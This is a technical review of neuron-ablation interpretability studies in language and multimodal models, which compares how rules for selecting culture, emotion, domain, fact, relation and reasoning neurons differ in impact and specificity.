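LAP ranks the always-active neuron first, although that neuron has almost nothing to do with A specifically. Entropy alone would rank the almost silent neuron first, or the neuron active on both A and B if the activity filter removes the almost silent one. MAD's top neuron is the one that fires on everything except A, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. Zeroing that neuron would probably hurt performance on the other cultures more than on A. Only ConAct's top neuron is active mostly on A.

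### Results for 25 cultures

For each culture, Zhao and colleagues zeroed 1% of neurons, or about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each cell below shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, first on the culture the neurons were chosen for and then on the other cultures.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | +0.96 / +1.07 | +1.00 / +0.89 | −2.50 / −2.74 |
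| LAPE | +0.56 / +0.61 | −0.74 / −0.37 | −4.43 / −4.44 |
| MAD | −4.64 / −1.31 | −4.20 / −1.34 | −1.46 / −0.53 |
| ConAct | −5.52 / −0.64 | −4.33 / −0.72 | −1.39 / −0.63 |

LAP has no specificity in any of the models. A typical neuron's firing rate hardly differs between cultures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the standard deviation across cultures averages only 1.5 percentage points. So mostly the same neurons fire most often on Bulgarian and Japanese questions, and the 25 sets are probably almost the same. This would explain why ablating them changed about 17% of Qwen's answers whichever culture was tested. In Pangea the figure was about 24%.

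One possible reason Qwen's accuracy stayed intact despite so many changed answers is that a mild, general disturbance mostly changes answers with narrow margins. Qwen answers about 60% of the questions correctly, and many of its narrow-margin answers are probably wrong, so it could gain about as many right answers as it loses.

LAPE's lack of specificity follows almost directly from its procedure. All 25 cultures' sets came from a pool of low-entropy neurons at most five times the size of one set, so the average neuron in the pool belonged to at least five sets. The last step also ranks neurons by firing rate, as LAP does. In LLaVA, ablating the LAPE sets did more damage than ablating any others, but in Qwen it changed only 4.6% of the answers on the chosen culture, the same as ablating random neurons. The selection rule can't predict this difference between the models, because entropy doesn't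 measure what a neuron's output does.

In Qwen and Pangea, ablating the neurons selected by either MAD or ConAct has a clearly specific effect, but ConAct causes about half as much spillover as MAD. MAD can select neurons that fire on several cultures, or on all cultures but one, whereas ConAct ranks such neurons low or excludes them. ConAct never puts a neuron in two sets, but its 25 sets of 1% together make up a quarter of all the MLP neurons, so many of the selected neurons may respond only slightly more strongly to their culture than to others.

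In LLaVA, ConAct's impact is only 1.39 points. Zhao and colleagues had expected the rule to be less useful there, because few of LLaVA's neurons vary much between cultures relative to their average activity. The standard deviation of a neuron's firing rates across cultures exceeds the mean for 12.27% of neurons in Qwen and 9.57% in Pangea, but for only 148 neurons (0.03%) in LLaVA. This happens only when a neuron concentrates its firing on a minority of the cultures. For example, a neuron that fires equally often on some cultures and never on the rest meets this condition only if it fires on at most 12 of the 25.

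The firing rates of LLaVA's neurons have a slightly higher average standard deviation than Qwen's (2.0 points versus 1.5), but they vary around a higher base rate. ConAct measures a difference in rates, while zeroing a neuron removes all of its activity. A neuron with rates of 0.60 on one culture and 0.50 on the others therefore gets the same score as one with rates of 0.10 and 0, even though zeroing the first neuron affects every culture and not just one. Selecting neurons by firing rate is of little use when none are highly concentrated on one culture, though LLaVA may still have components that are specific in their output.

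The comparison also covers fewer independent cases than it seems to, because Pangea's language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, is the direct predecessor of the one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two models with similar results are therefore closely related, and LLaVA is the only unrelated one.

### Layers and finer categories

The rules also select neurons in different layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the layer counts show that the selected neurons cluster in the first of the 28 layers and around layers 6 to 8. The paper's introduction describes a concentration in middle to late layers, but the counts are the better guide. In LLaVA, MAD mostly chose neurons in layers 15 to 24, while ConAct chose relatively more in layers 0 to 6. Zhao and colleagues had expected the two rules to choose similar neurons in that model. The two sets of neurons had effects of nearly the same size, so for each culture the model seems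 to have at least two largely different groups of neurons whose effects are weak and only partly specific.

Specificity also seems to decrease when the categories are more alike. Zhao and colleagues used ConAct to select neurons separately for each of seven Spanish-speaking countries. Ablating a country's neurons lowered accuracy on that country by up to 6.8 points (for Mexico), and ablating Chile's neurons changed 12.0% of the answers on Chile. But ablating one country's neurons often changed 7.5% to 12% of the answers on another. Among the 25 broader groups, ablation changed an average of only 4.25% of the answers on other cultures. Countries that share a language and much of their food and architecture probably share many of the neurons that respond to them.

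### What a firing rate leaves out

A firing rate measures how often a neuron's gate is open, but not how large the activation is, which direction the output points or which tokens matter to the answer. An image usually has many more tokens than a short question, so the rates mostly reflect activity on the image. If a question and its image total 500 tokens, a neuron that fires only on the last token of every Bulgarian question has a firing rate of 0.002 on those questions. None of the four rules would be likely to select it, even if its output determined the answer.

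*MINER* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of modality-specific neurons, which matter for one kind of input such as text, images or sound. The researchers scored each neuron separately on each modality's tokens, using the firing rate and four alternatives: the mean activation, the largest activation, and two averages weighted by attention. They then zeroed 2% of the neurons.

In their comparison of measures, ablating random sets of neurons left the score at 0.89 or 0.90, the same as in the intact model, and ablating sets chosen by firing rate left it at 0.88 or 0.89. With sets chosen by the largest activation, the score fell as low as 0.66, and with a combination of the mean and the largest activation it fell to 0.17. The 0.17 was the most extreme result among the many combinations they tried, and the same two measures gave 0.81 to 0.83 under their other ways of dividing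 the selection among layers and modalities. The size of the activation still clearly helped them find neurons with a large effect.

In their main experiments, however, Huang and colleagues removed the neurons for all modalities together. Qwen2-VL's average score over several tests fell from 0.56 to between 0.24 and 0.51, depending on which datasets they used to choose the neurons, and Qwen2-Audio's fell from 0.69 to between 0.31 and 0.41. Removing the neurons together shows their impact, but not whether the neurons for images matter more for images than for text.

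Some of the damage seems very general. When Huang and colleagues ablated neurons in Qwen2-Audio that they had chosen using LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the model's score on transcribing that speech fell only from 0.94 to 0.85, but its accuracy on MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, fell from 0.40 to 0.01. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so the model must have mostly stopped giving usable answers. Ranking neurons by their largest activation may select some that help produce massive activations, which would explain this collapse, although the study doesn't test this.

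### Emotions in speech and faces

Xiutian Zhao, lead author of the culture study, has since applied the same rules to emotions with Schuller and Sisman in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026). They played recordings of speech to three models and asked them to choose the speaker's emotion from a list. They zeroed 0.5% of the MLP neurons in each model's language model and averaged the results over three collections of recordings. The cells again show the change in accuracy on the targeted emotion and then on the others.

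| Rule | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAP | −7.62 / −7.33 | +0.27 / −0.55 | −34.62 / −35.30 |
| LAPE | +1.04 / +0.04 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −6.49 / −1.88 |
| MAD | −13.09 / +0.19 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −15.17 / −1.96 |
| ConAct | −13.50 / +1.75 | −11.65 / +0.44 | −14.63 / +0.70 |

Ablating random sets of neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. MAD and ConAct had a larger impact than in the culture study, even with half the share of neurons ablated, and caused almost no harmful spillover. LAP had the largest impact in the table and no specificity. In Audio Flamingo 3, it lowered accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion, to roughly the level of guessing. The same rule had almost no effect in Kimi-Audio, so a high firing rate is weak evidence that a model depends on a neuron.

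The speech study also addresses two weaknesses of the culture study. In pilot checks, Zhao and colleagues compared their random control with one that matched the number of neurons in each layer, and the two had similar effects. They also chose neurons with ConAct on one collection of recordings and tested the ablation on another. For many of the sets, ablation still lowered accuracy mainly on the emotion the neurons were chosen for, so these neurons can't depend only on quirks of one collection. The transfer was uneven and was least reliable for neurons chosen for neutral speech.

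Part of the specificity may come from the design of the test. The category is always the answer in the emotion study but usually not in the culture study, where the options for a question about Bulgaria might be four foods or four buildings. Suppose an ablation only makes a model less likely to answer "anger". Accuracy would fall on angry recordings and rise a little on the others, because the model would mistake fewer of them for anger. The neurons would look highly specific even if the model still detected anger in the voice as well as before.

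The selection procedure makes this more likely. Because the researchers record activity only on correct answers, the model answered "anger" in every "anger" example. A neuron that helps produce that answer would fire on these examples as reliably as one that detects an angry tone. A shift in answers would also produce small gains on other emotions, which appear in all three models after ConAct ablations. Zhao and colleagues also tried multiplying the same neurons' activations instead of zeroing them. With ConAct, accuracy on the chosen emotion rose by about 2 to 3 points and accuracy on the others fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which fits the same explanation.

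Facial expressions give similar results. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, used ConAct in three models that accept both images and sound. In Gemma-4-12B, zeroing the neurons for one facial emotion lowered accuracy on that emotion by 25.80 points on average and raised it on the other four by 2.53 points. With five equally common emotions, the change in overall accuracy is

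$$\frac{-25.80 + 4 \times 2.53}{5} \approx -3.1$$

points. The gains on the other emotions therefore made up for well over a third of the loss. In each of the three models, on faces and on speech, accuracy on the chosen emotion fell and accuracy on the others rose slightly. The researchers shuffled the order of the options, which rules out a preference for a particular letter but not a preference for a particular emotion. Counting how often the ablated model gives each answer, right or wrong, would help separate a loss of perception from a shift in answers.

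They also ablated the neurons chosen from faces while testing on speech, and the reverse. In both directions, ablation tended to hurt recognition of the matching emotion more than the others. The face and speech sets had few neurons in common, but they overlapped more for matching emotions than for different ones. The models therefore seem to have some components that serve an emotion in both modalities. Neurons that favour a particular answer would also fit this description, since the answers are the same for faces and voices.

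### Neurons for domains and modalities

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, looked for neurons that serve a whole type of input. They applied an entropy rule much like LAPE to five visual domains: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, views from a car, and aerial or satellite photographs. In two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, they selected neurons from the image encoder, the language model, and the module connecting them.

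Zeroing all of a domain's neurons lowered accuracy on that domain by at most 4.0 points. The largest drop was in LLaVA-NeXT, from 42.5% to 38.5% on aerial and satellite images. But the same ablations changed LLaVA-NeXT's last-layer hidden states by 17% to 50% of their size. Huo and colleagues concluded that the models don't fully use domain-specific information.

Huo and colleagues' controls leave room for other explanations. Random ablation of the same number of neurons also changed LLaVA-NeXT's last hidden states by 8% to 33%, so part of the change is unrelated to the domains. Zeroing only the language model's neurons changed the hidden states by 0.1% or less, so almost all of the rest came from the image encoder. Zeroing the encoder's neurons may also have changed the hidden states in directions that don't affect the answer. Because Huo and colleagues tested each set only on its own domain,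 the accuracy results measure impact and not spillover.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, rank neurons by a score that does include the output. It multiplies a neuron's activation on the last token by the amount each unit of activation adds to the answer's logit, which is close to the direct effect described earlier. They asked vision-language models about the same fact once with a text-only question that named a person or thing and once with a picture in place of the name.

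In InstructBLIP, the 1,000 top-ranked neurons for each of the two kinds of question overlapped by 0.022, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. In Qwen-VL, the overlap was about 0.3. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store knowledge in separate pathways for each modality.

They tested this by editing the neurons rather than ablating them. They trained a small change to each selected neuron's output vector until the model gave a new answer to the question. If the pathways were fully separate, editing the image neurons would not change the answers to text-only questions. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, editing only the text neurons had a fairly separate effect. The model gave the new answer to 66% of the text-only questions and 26% of the questions with an image.

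InstructBLIP's sets of neurons overlapped the least, but their effects were less separate. Editing only its image neurons, using only questions with images, changed 84% of the answers to those questions and 87% of the answers to text-only questions. A neuron outside the top 1,000 for text can still be active on text, and changing its output then affects text too. Two sets with almost no neurons in common can therefore influence the same answers, so a small overlap is weak evidence that ablating one set would leave intact the abilities the other supports.

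### When an ablation raises accuracy

Several of these ablations improved performance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the removed neurons sometimes carry misleading or overly dominant signals, so removing them resembles useful pruning. This can happen in principle, since some neurons lower the logit of the right answer, but many of the reported gains are small enough to be noise.

Chance could easily produce the gain of about one point seen after removing the LAP neurons from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When 17% of the answers change, the standard error of the average over these 25 cultures can be as large as 0.7 points. The larger gains come from smaller tests. When Zhao and colleagues selected neurons separately for six Indian language groups, ablating the Marathi neurons raised accuracy on the 101 Marathi questions by 4.0 points, which is four more right answers.

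*MMNeuron* reports a gain that the ablation probably didn't cause. When Huo and colleagues zeroed all of LLaVA-NeXT's driving neurons, its score on driving questions rose from 20.6 to 24.2. The score rose by the same amount when they zeroed only the few driving neurons in the connecting module. By their measurements, that smaller ablation changed the final hidden states by 0.0%, and it didn't change accuracy on the four other domains. An ablation that doesn't alter the hidden states can't improve the answers, so the most likely cause is some difference in how they evaluated the intact model on this one test.

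Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, also report a gain from ablation, and they used a better control. They studied M2D, a 12-layer model that learns from sound without labels, and trained a simple classifier on its output for each task. They used an entropy rule modelled on LAPE to find neurons for ten music genres, and the rule assigned 26 neurons to both "classical" and "jazz". Zeroing those 26 of the model's 36,864 neurons raised accuracy on "country" and "pop". Zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect.

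Kawamura and colleagues propose that the classifier relied too much on these neurons. If some country recordings resemble jazz, for instance, removing evidence for jazz would let the classifier label them correctly. The same competition between answers could explain the gains on other emotions. The intact model already classified all the classical and jazz recordings correctly, and if those answers had wide margins, it could lose some of the evidence for them without making a mistake. However, the music collection has only 100 recordings per genre, so the gains may depend on a handful of them.

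Zeroing 22 neurons that the rule had assigned to both anger and happiness in recorded speech lowered accuracy on both emotions, with only minor changes on the others. Anger and happiness are both high-arousal emotions, so these neurons may respond to energetic speech rather than to either emotion. In the same study, neurons for the sound of a train overlapped more with neurons for wind than with neurons for trains in a second collection, probably because many of the train recordings contain wind noise. A selection rule can therefore give a neuron a label that is wrong or narrower than what the neuron responds to.

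*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) reports improvements in loss instead of accuracy. Its ablations remove directions, not neurons, from the encoder's output just before it enters the language model. These are the directions in which the output least resembles text. When the encoder had not learned to align its output with text, removing them improved the language model's loss, although it also removed information. According to the paper, a language model trained mainly on text can't use these directions, so they interfere with its predictions. For an image encoder that had learned to align its output with text, every ablation changed the loss by less than 1%.

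## Removing languages, facts and reasoning skills from language models

Zhao and colleagues selected neurons for cultures, and ablating them separated 25 broad groups better than seven Spanish-speaking countries. In text-only language models, researchers have tried to remove a wider range of categories, from a single fact to reasoning about other people. Broad categories might separate better because they have less in common. But the studies also differ in how they select neurons, what they replace the ablated activations with and what they test, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern.

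### Single facts

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model stores each fact in a small number of "knowledge neurons". Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, describe the method and test it. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and the answer is French. If $P(a)$ is the probability of the right answer when neuron $n$ has activation $a$, and $a_n$ is its normal activation, the neuron's score is

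$$\text{score}_n = a_n \int_0^1 P'(\alpha a_n)\, d\alpha = P(a_n) - P(0)$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of the answer's probability to the neuron's activation as that activation rises from zero to its normal value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals the drop in probability when a researcher zeroes that neuron alone. The method therefore ranks neurons by their impact on one prompt. It doesn't measure their impact on other facts, so it can select neurons the model needs for many facts.

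Huang and colleagues checked whether the method finds the same neurons when the wording of a fact changes. They took 1,000 facts, had GPT-4o reword each one four times, and applied the method to all five versions in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The method selected about 15 neurons per prompt, and the sets for two versions of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% (the paper's introduction gives 27.5%). They conclude that the method isn't faithful to the fact. Still, two random sets of 15 neurons out of several hundred thousand would almost never share one, so the method finds neurons with some connection to the fact.

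They also zeroed the selected neurons, which made the right answer less likely for 72.4% of the facts. Zeroing the same number of random neurons made it less likely for 82.6%. Doubling the selected neurons' activations made the right answer more likely for 85.1% of the facts, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. They argue from these results that the link between the selected neurons and individual facts is unproven.

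These percentages count only the direction of each change. A random set that lowers a probability from 0.400 to 0.399 counts as much as a selected set that lowers it from 0.400 to 0.100. In a later comparison, the same paper reports that knowledge neurons had an effect on performance 11.4 points larger than that of the best of several random sets, so they seem to have some impact. Zeroing them sometimes made the right answer more likely, which is odd because, by the formula, zeroing any one of them alone should make it less likely. Either the neurons interact strongly or the estimates of their scores are inaccurate. The tests don't measure whether zeroing the neurons affects other facts.

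Successfully editing a fact in one layer is weak evidence that the layer stored it, though some researchers make that inference. ROME, an editing method, rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. Huang and colleagues tried such edits in all the layers of GPT-J and found that other layers worked about as well as the one used in ROME.

It could be possible to remove facts individually even if no neuron is used for only one fact. Suppose that a model has 500,000 neurons and stores a million facts in 15 neurons each. Each neuron then helps store 30 facts on average. Zeroing all 15 neurons of one fact removes everything that stores it. This also affects about 435 other facts, but most of those lose only one of their 15 neurons. To remove a fact this way, researchers have to find nearly all of its neurons. If the neurons they find for one wording of the fact include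 only a third of those used for another wording, zeroing them leaves the other two thirds intact.

### Kinds of fact

A relation, such as the one between a company and its chief executive, covers many facts, so researchers can use some of them to select neurons and others to test the ablation.

Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, chose which neurons to ablate without running the model. A neuron's input weights form a vector with as many entries as the vectors that represent tokens, so the two can be compared. They found the neurons whose input weights were closest in direction to the vector for "CEO" and set those weights to zero. They then asked each model for the chief executives of 500 large American companies and, as a control, for national capitals.

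The table shows accuracy with 2% of the neurons removed. The figures appear to be percentages of the intact model's accuracy, because a model as small as GPT-2 is unlikely to identify most of these executives correctly.

| Model | CEOs, "CEO" neurons removed | CEOs, random neurons removed | Capitals, "CEO" neurons removed | Capitals, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (355M) | 41.4 | 83.1 | 88.4 | 93.0 |
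| OPT-6.7B | 7.2 | 86.6 | 100.0 | 98.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 13.6 | 75.9 | 70.8 | 96.0 |
| OPT-66B | 23.7 | 90.5 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Bloom-176B | 15.0 | 87.3 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

In OPT-6.7B and Bloom-176B, the ablation removed most knowledge of CEOs and almost no knowledge of capitals. GPT-NeoX lost much of both. Model size didn't predict how well the method worked. In four of the five models, random removal also hurt performance more on the CEO questions than on the capital questions. The CEO facts are therefore more fragile, but this fragility accounts for only a small part of the difference.

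Capitals are an easy control because they have little to do with companies. The locations of company headquarters would be a harder one. It is also unclear whether the models lost the names of the CEOs or the ability to interpret the question. Neurons whose input weights resemble the token "CEO" probably help the model process that word, so ablating them may have caused only the second problem. Asking "Who runs Nvidia?", which avoids the word, would help to distinguish the two.

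Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also applied the method to toxic language, a much broader target. They averaged the vectors of 24 toxic tokens and zeroed the neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the average. Removing about 1% of neurons this way reduced toxic outputs by more than 35%, while random removal had no effect. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 31.8 to 49.0 on toxic prompts and from 11.2 to 15.1 on Wikipedia. Loss therefore rose by 0.43 on toxic prompts and by 0.30, more than two-thirds as much, on Wikipedia. In OPT-6.7B, the model with no loss of capitals in the CEO test, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 8.6 to 64.1.

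### Relations tested against one another

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, used harder controls. In Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, they selected a set of neurons for each of twelve relations and tested every set on all twelve.

For each relation, they recorded every neuron's average output on prompts about that relation and on four times as many prompts about the other relations. They scored the neuron by average precision, which is 1 if its output is higher on every prompt about the relation than on any other prompt. A neuron with no connection to the relation scores about 0.2. This measures selectivity, since it ignores the effects of the neuron's output.

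They then zeroed the 3,000 top-ranked neurons and tested the model on 50 new facts about different people, companies or places. They count each column of an MLP block's three weight matrices as a neuron, so some of their neurons are coordinates of the block's output. By this count, 3,000 neurons are about 0.4% of the total in the smaller model.

Zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the test facts involved different subjects, the selected neurons can't be tied only to particular names. The effect varied greatly between relations. In the 7B model, removing 50 neurons lowered accuracy on the constellations of stars from 80% to 50%. The model still got about 20% of people's occupations right after 50,000 neurons were removed.

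Many facts survived the removal of 3,000 neurons. Liu and colleagues suspected that models store common facts more robustly, so they counted how many documents in Dolma, a public collection of training text, mention both halves of each fact. For most relations, the surviving facts were more common on average than the lost ones. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model ($p = 0.03$) but not in the 7B model ($p = 0.11$).

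Removing two groups of neurons together also caused errors that removing either group alone did not. Across the twelve relations, the 7B model answered 103 questions correctly with 1,000 neurons removed but incorrectly with 3,000 removed. When Liu and colleagues removed only the 2,000 additional neurons, the model failed on 25 of these questions. It answered the other 78 correctly as long as either group remained, which is consistent with duplication or self-repair.

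Average accuracy on the other relations stayed about the same until Liu and colleagues had removed 3,000 to 10,000 neurons. But there were large effects on some individual relations. The sets for people's mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and removing the father set also lowered accuracy on mothers. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly lowered accuracy on the athlete's position, but removing the position neurons did not have the same effect on sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can infer the position. Such a dependence would limit specificity even if the two relations shared no neurons.

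Removing 50,000 neurons for company headquarters brought performance on all the relations close to zero. Removing most other sets of that size did much less damage to other relations, so this set may contain a few units that the whole model depends on, like those that Qin and colleagues found.

Removing neurons for one relation sometimes appeared to improve accuracy on another. In the 7B model, accuracy on facts about people's mothers rose after removing neurons for 5 of the 11 other relations. Removing neurons for company chief executives slightly improved accuracy on company headquarters in both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that neurons for one relation sometimes interfere with another.

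The tests are too small to establish this for most pairs. With 50 questions, each answer is worth 2 points, and if an ablation changes 10% of the answers, the standard error can be as large as 4.5 points. Even if the ablations had no real effect on questions about mothers, 5 gains out of 11 would not be surprising. Some results also differ between the two models. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country improved accuracy on its continent in the 7B model but lowered it in the 13B model.

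Liu and colleagues used only English prompts to select the neurons, but removing them from the 7B model also lowered accuracy on nearly all the relations in German, Spanish and French, and in Chinese and Japanese where the model had known the answers. Many of these neurons therefore seem to help the model answer questions about a relation regardless of language.

### Languages and cultures

Other neurons seem to be specific to a language, regardless of topic. Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced LAPE, an entropy-based rule for finding them. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) uses LAPE to study whether models represent a culture separately from its language.

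Zeroing a neuron that fires only on Persian text should have almost no effect on other languages, because the neuron is already inactive on them. Its outputs can also be specific to Persian, because languages differ in which tokens come next. Factual relations such as "mother of" and "father of" have neither advantage, because questions about them use nearly the same words.

The position of the neurons fits this account. Liu and colleagues found most relation neurons in the middle layers, and they contrast this with earlier work that found language neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. In the multilingual models that Namazifard and Galke studied, language neurons were mostly in the upper layers. Plausibly, the middle layers process meaning in a form that several languages share, while layers near the ends convert between that form and the words of one language.

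Namazifard and Galke selected language neurons using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of six languages: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. To select culture neurons, they applied the same rule to 10 million tokens per culture from a collection of proverbs, survey statements, social norms, poetry and other material. They call a culture neuron "pure" if it is not also a neuron for that culture's language. On average, 56.7% of culture neurons were pure.

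Namazifard and Galke zeroed each set of neurons in four models and measured perplexity on separate text from all six cultures. Removing a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture and changed it very little on the other five. Removing random neurons had a negligible effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only the pure neurons had about 76.3% of the effect of removing all the culture neurons. They conclude that models hold much of their cultural knowledge in neurons that are largely independent of language.

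The impact and low spillover seem well supported, but the culture neurons' independence from language is less certain. The text for each culture appears to be mostly in that culture's language. One German item, for example, is "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life"). A neuron that responds to German grammar could therefore be mistaken for a culture neuron unless the subtraction removes it. The subtraction removes only neurons that fell within the lowest 1% on Wikipedia, so a neuron just outside that limit would count as pure. So would a neuron that responds to informal German, which is common in conversation but rare in an encyclopedia.

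Perplexity makes it harder to tell whether a model has lost knowledge of German culture, because it rises whenever the model predicts German words less well, even if that knowledge is intact. Testing the pure neurons on German Wikipedia, or on English statements about German culture, would better separate the loss of cultural knowledge from the loss of language ability.

Zhao and colleagues wrote all their culture questions in English and found no specificity with their version of LAPE. This suggests that the clean separation Namazifard and Galke report is partly due to differences in language, although the two studies also differ in the number of cultures, the measure of damage and how they assigned neurons to cultures.

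### Skills and the format of a task

Huang and colleagues argue that researchers can locate what the examples in a dataset have in common, but not individual facts. They averaged the knowledge-neuron score over 700 to 2,400 examples from each of several datasets and kept the neurons whose averages were furthest from the mean, about 0.1% to 0.3% of all neurons. When they split the maths dataset GSM8K in half and selected neurons from each half, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 96% in Llama-2-7B.

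They zeroed these neurons, which they call capability neurons, to test their effect. The table shows how many points Llama-2-7B's scores fell on classifying emotions in text, judging film reviews and writing code.

| Neurons zeroed | Drop on emotions | Drop on film reviews | Drop on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 16 | 37 | 4.2 |
| Emotions | 14 | 36 | 5.8 |
| Code | 16 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

Zeroing the neurons clearly has an impact, since zeroing random sets changed the scores by only a fraction of a point. But zeroing the emotion neurons lowered the emotion score slightly less than zeroing the maths or code neurons did. The specificity gap is −2 points for emotions and 3 points for code. The impact on maths can't be measured, because the intact model scored zero on GSM8K.

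Huang and colleagues note that the maths and emotion sets share about 40% of their neurons, which they attribute to skills both tasks need, such as answering multiple-choice questions. These shared skills may also explain why training only the maths neurons raised the maths score from zero to about 25%, and training only the emotion neurons, on emotion data, raised it to about 24%. If the questions have four options, guessing would give 25%, so both kinds of training may have taught the model little more than how to give an answer in the expected form.

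Evidence that format matters also comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many experts. They scored each neuron by the size of what it adds to the residual stream:

$$\text{importance}_n = \lVert o_n \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left(p_t\, a_{n,t}\right)^2}$$

Here $o_n$ is the neuron's output vector, $a_{n,t}$ is its activation on token $t$, and $p_t$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, which is zero if the expert doesn't run.

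The researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each domain, including mathematics, medicine and code. In six models, sets from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%, and sets for different domains overlapped by 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. But sets selected using multiple-choice questions and free-text tasks on the same kind of content overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. A set of neurons selected for "medicine" may therefore depend heavily on the format of the medical questions.

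Zhou and colleagues also ablated the top neurons for each domain and reported that the models rely on them, which is evidence of impact. The overlaps can't show how much spillover to expect, because the score doesn't account for the direction of a neuron's output.

### Four domains of reasoning

Han and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task, they applied counterfactual ablation to 0.1% of the model's neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model), chosen from those that supported the right answer. The drops below are in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

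| Domain | Tasks | Own neurons, drop on other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, drop on other domains | Other domains' neurons, drop on this domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The paper's main result is an average drop of 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The paper averages over pairs of tasks, and 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, which has more than twice as many tasks as any other domain. Weighting each domain equally reduces the average within-domain drop to 19.1 points. The gap is still large and appears in all six models, with drops of 18 to 26 points within a domain and 2 to 4 points across domains. It is much smaller for social reasoning, where the difference was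 not statistically significant in either direction.

Some of the effect within a domain may come from tasks having similar formats. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and many of those differ only in whether the problem has two or three numbers and whether it uses digits or words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. Three of the social tasks use a similar template, which might explain some of the spillover between physical and social reasoning.

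After Han and colleagues accounted for how similar the prompts were, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than tasks from different domains. But the domain effect was much smaller with their best measure of sentence similarity (a coefficient of 0.14) than with three cruder measures (0.38 to 0.47). They checked this only for shared neurons, not for the effects of ablation.

Han and colleagues also looked for the same organization in GPT-2, which handles the language tasks fairly well but fails most of the reasoning tasks. In the large models, the neurons for two tasks in the same domain overlapped 3.5 to 5.9 times as much as those for two tasks in different domains. In GPT-2 the ratio was 2.7, and it fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. They infer that the separate groups of neurons appear only when a model can solve the tasks, and so can't result from the wording of the questions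 alone.

This comparison has limits as a control. It covers only which neurons the tasks share, because Han and colleagues didn't ablate them in GPT-2. They also kept only the questions that each large model answered correctly, but kept all the questions for GPT-2. Scores from questions that a model can't answer may be mostly noise, which would hide any structure in GPT-2.

The large drops depend on counterfactual ablation. With zero or mean ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, the drops within a domain were only 1.5 to 8.5 points, though they were still larger than the drops across domains.

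### Whether broader categories separate better

Broad categories appear easier to remove selectively than narrow ones. Languages and domains of reasoning separate fairly cleanly, while some pairs of relations are hard to separate, and the neurons for a single fact change with its wording. But the studies differ in almost every part of their design, which makes their results hard to compare.

| Category removed | Basis for selecting neurons | Replacement | Compared with |
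|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | One prompt | Zero | Random neurons |
| Company CEOs | The vector for one token | Zero | National capitals |
| Twelve relations | Many prompts per relation | Zero | One another |
| Six cultures | 10 million tokens per culture | Zero | One another |
| Four domains | Hundreds or thousands of question pairs per task | Counterfactual | One another |

Broad categories provide more examples, and averaging over more examples makes any score more stable. Suppose that a neuron's score on one prompt is its true score plus random noise. If the true scores have variance $s^2$ across neurons, the noise has variance $v^2$, and researchers average over $n$ prompts, two independent sets of scores will correlate at

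$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v^2/n}$$

If the noise variance is four times the true variance, the correlation is 0.2 with one prompt and 0.995 with 800. Huang and colleagues compared single prompts for facts but halves of a large dataset for capabilities, so the difference in the number of prompts alone could produce much of the gap between overlaps of 37% and 96%. A fairer test would average the scores over many wordings of one fact before selecting its neurons.

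The replacement also favours the broad domains, and most of their apparent advantage in impact disappears with zero ablation. The drops within a domain in Qwen2.5-32B were then similar in size to the 5.5 points for cultures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although Zhao and colleagues removed a larger share of the neurons.

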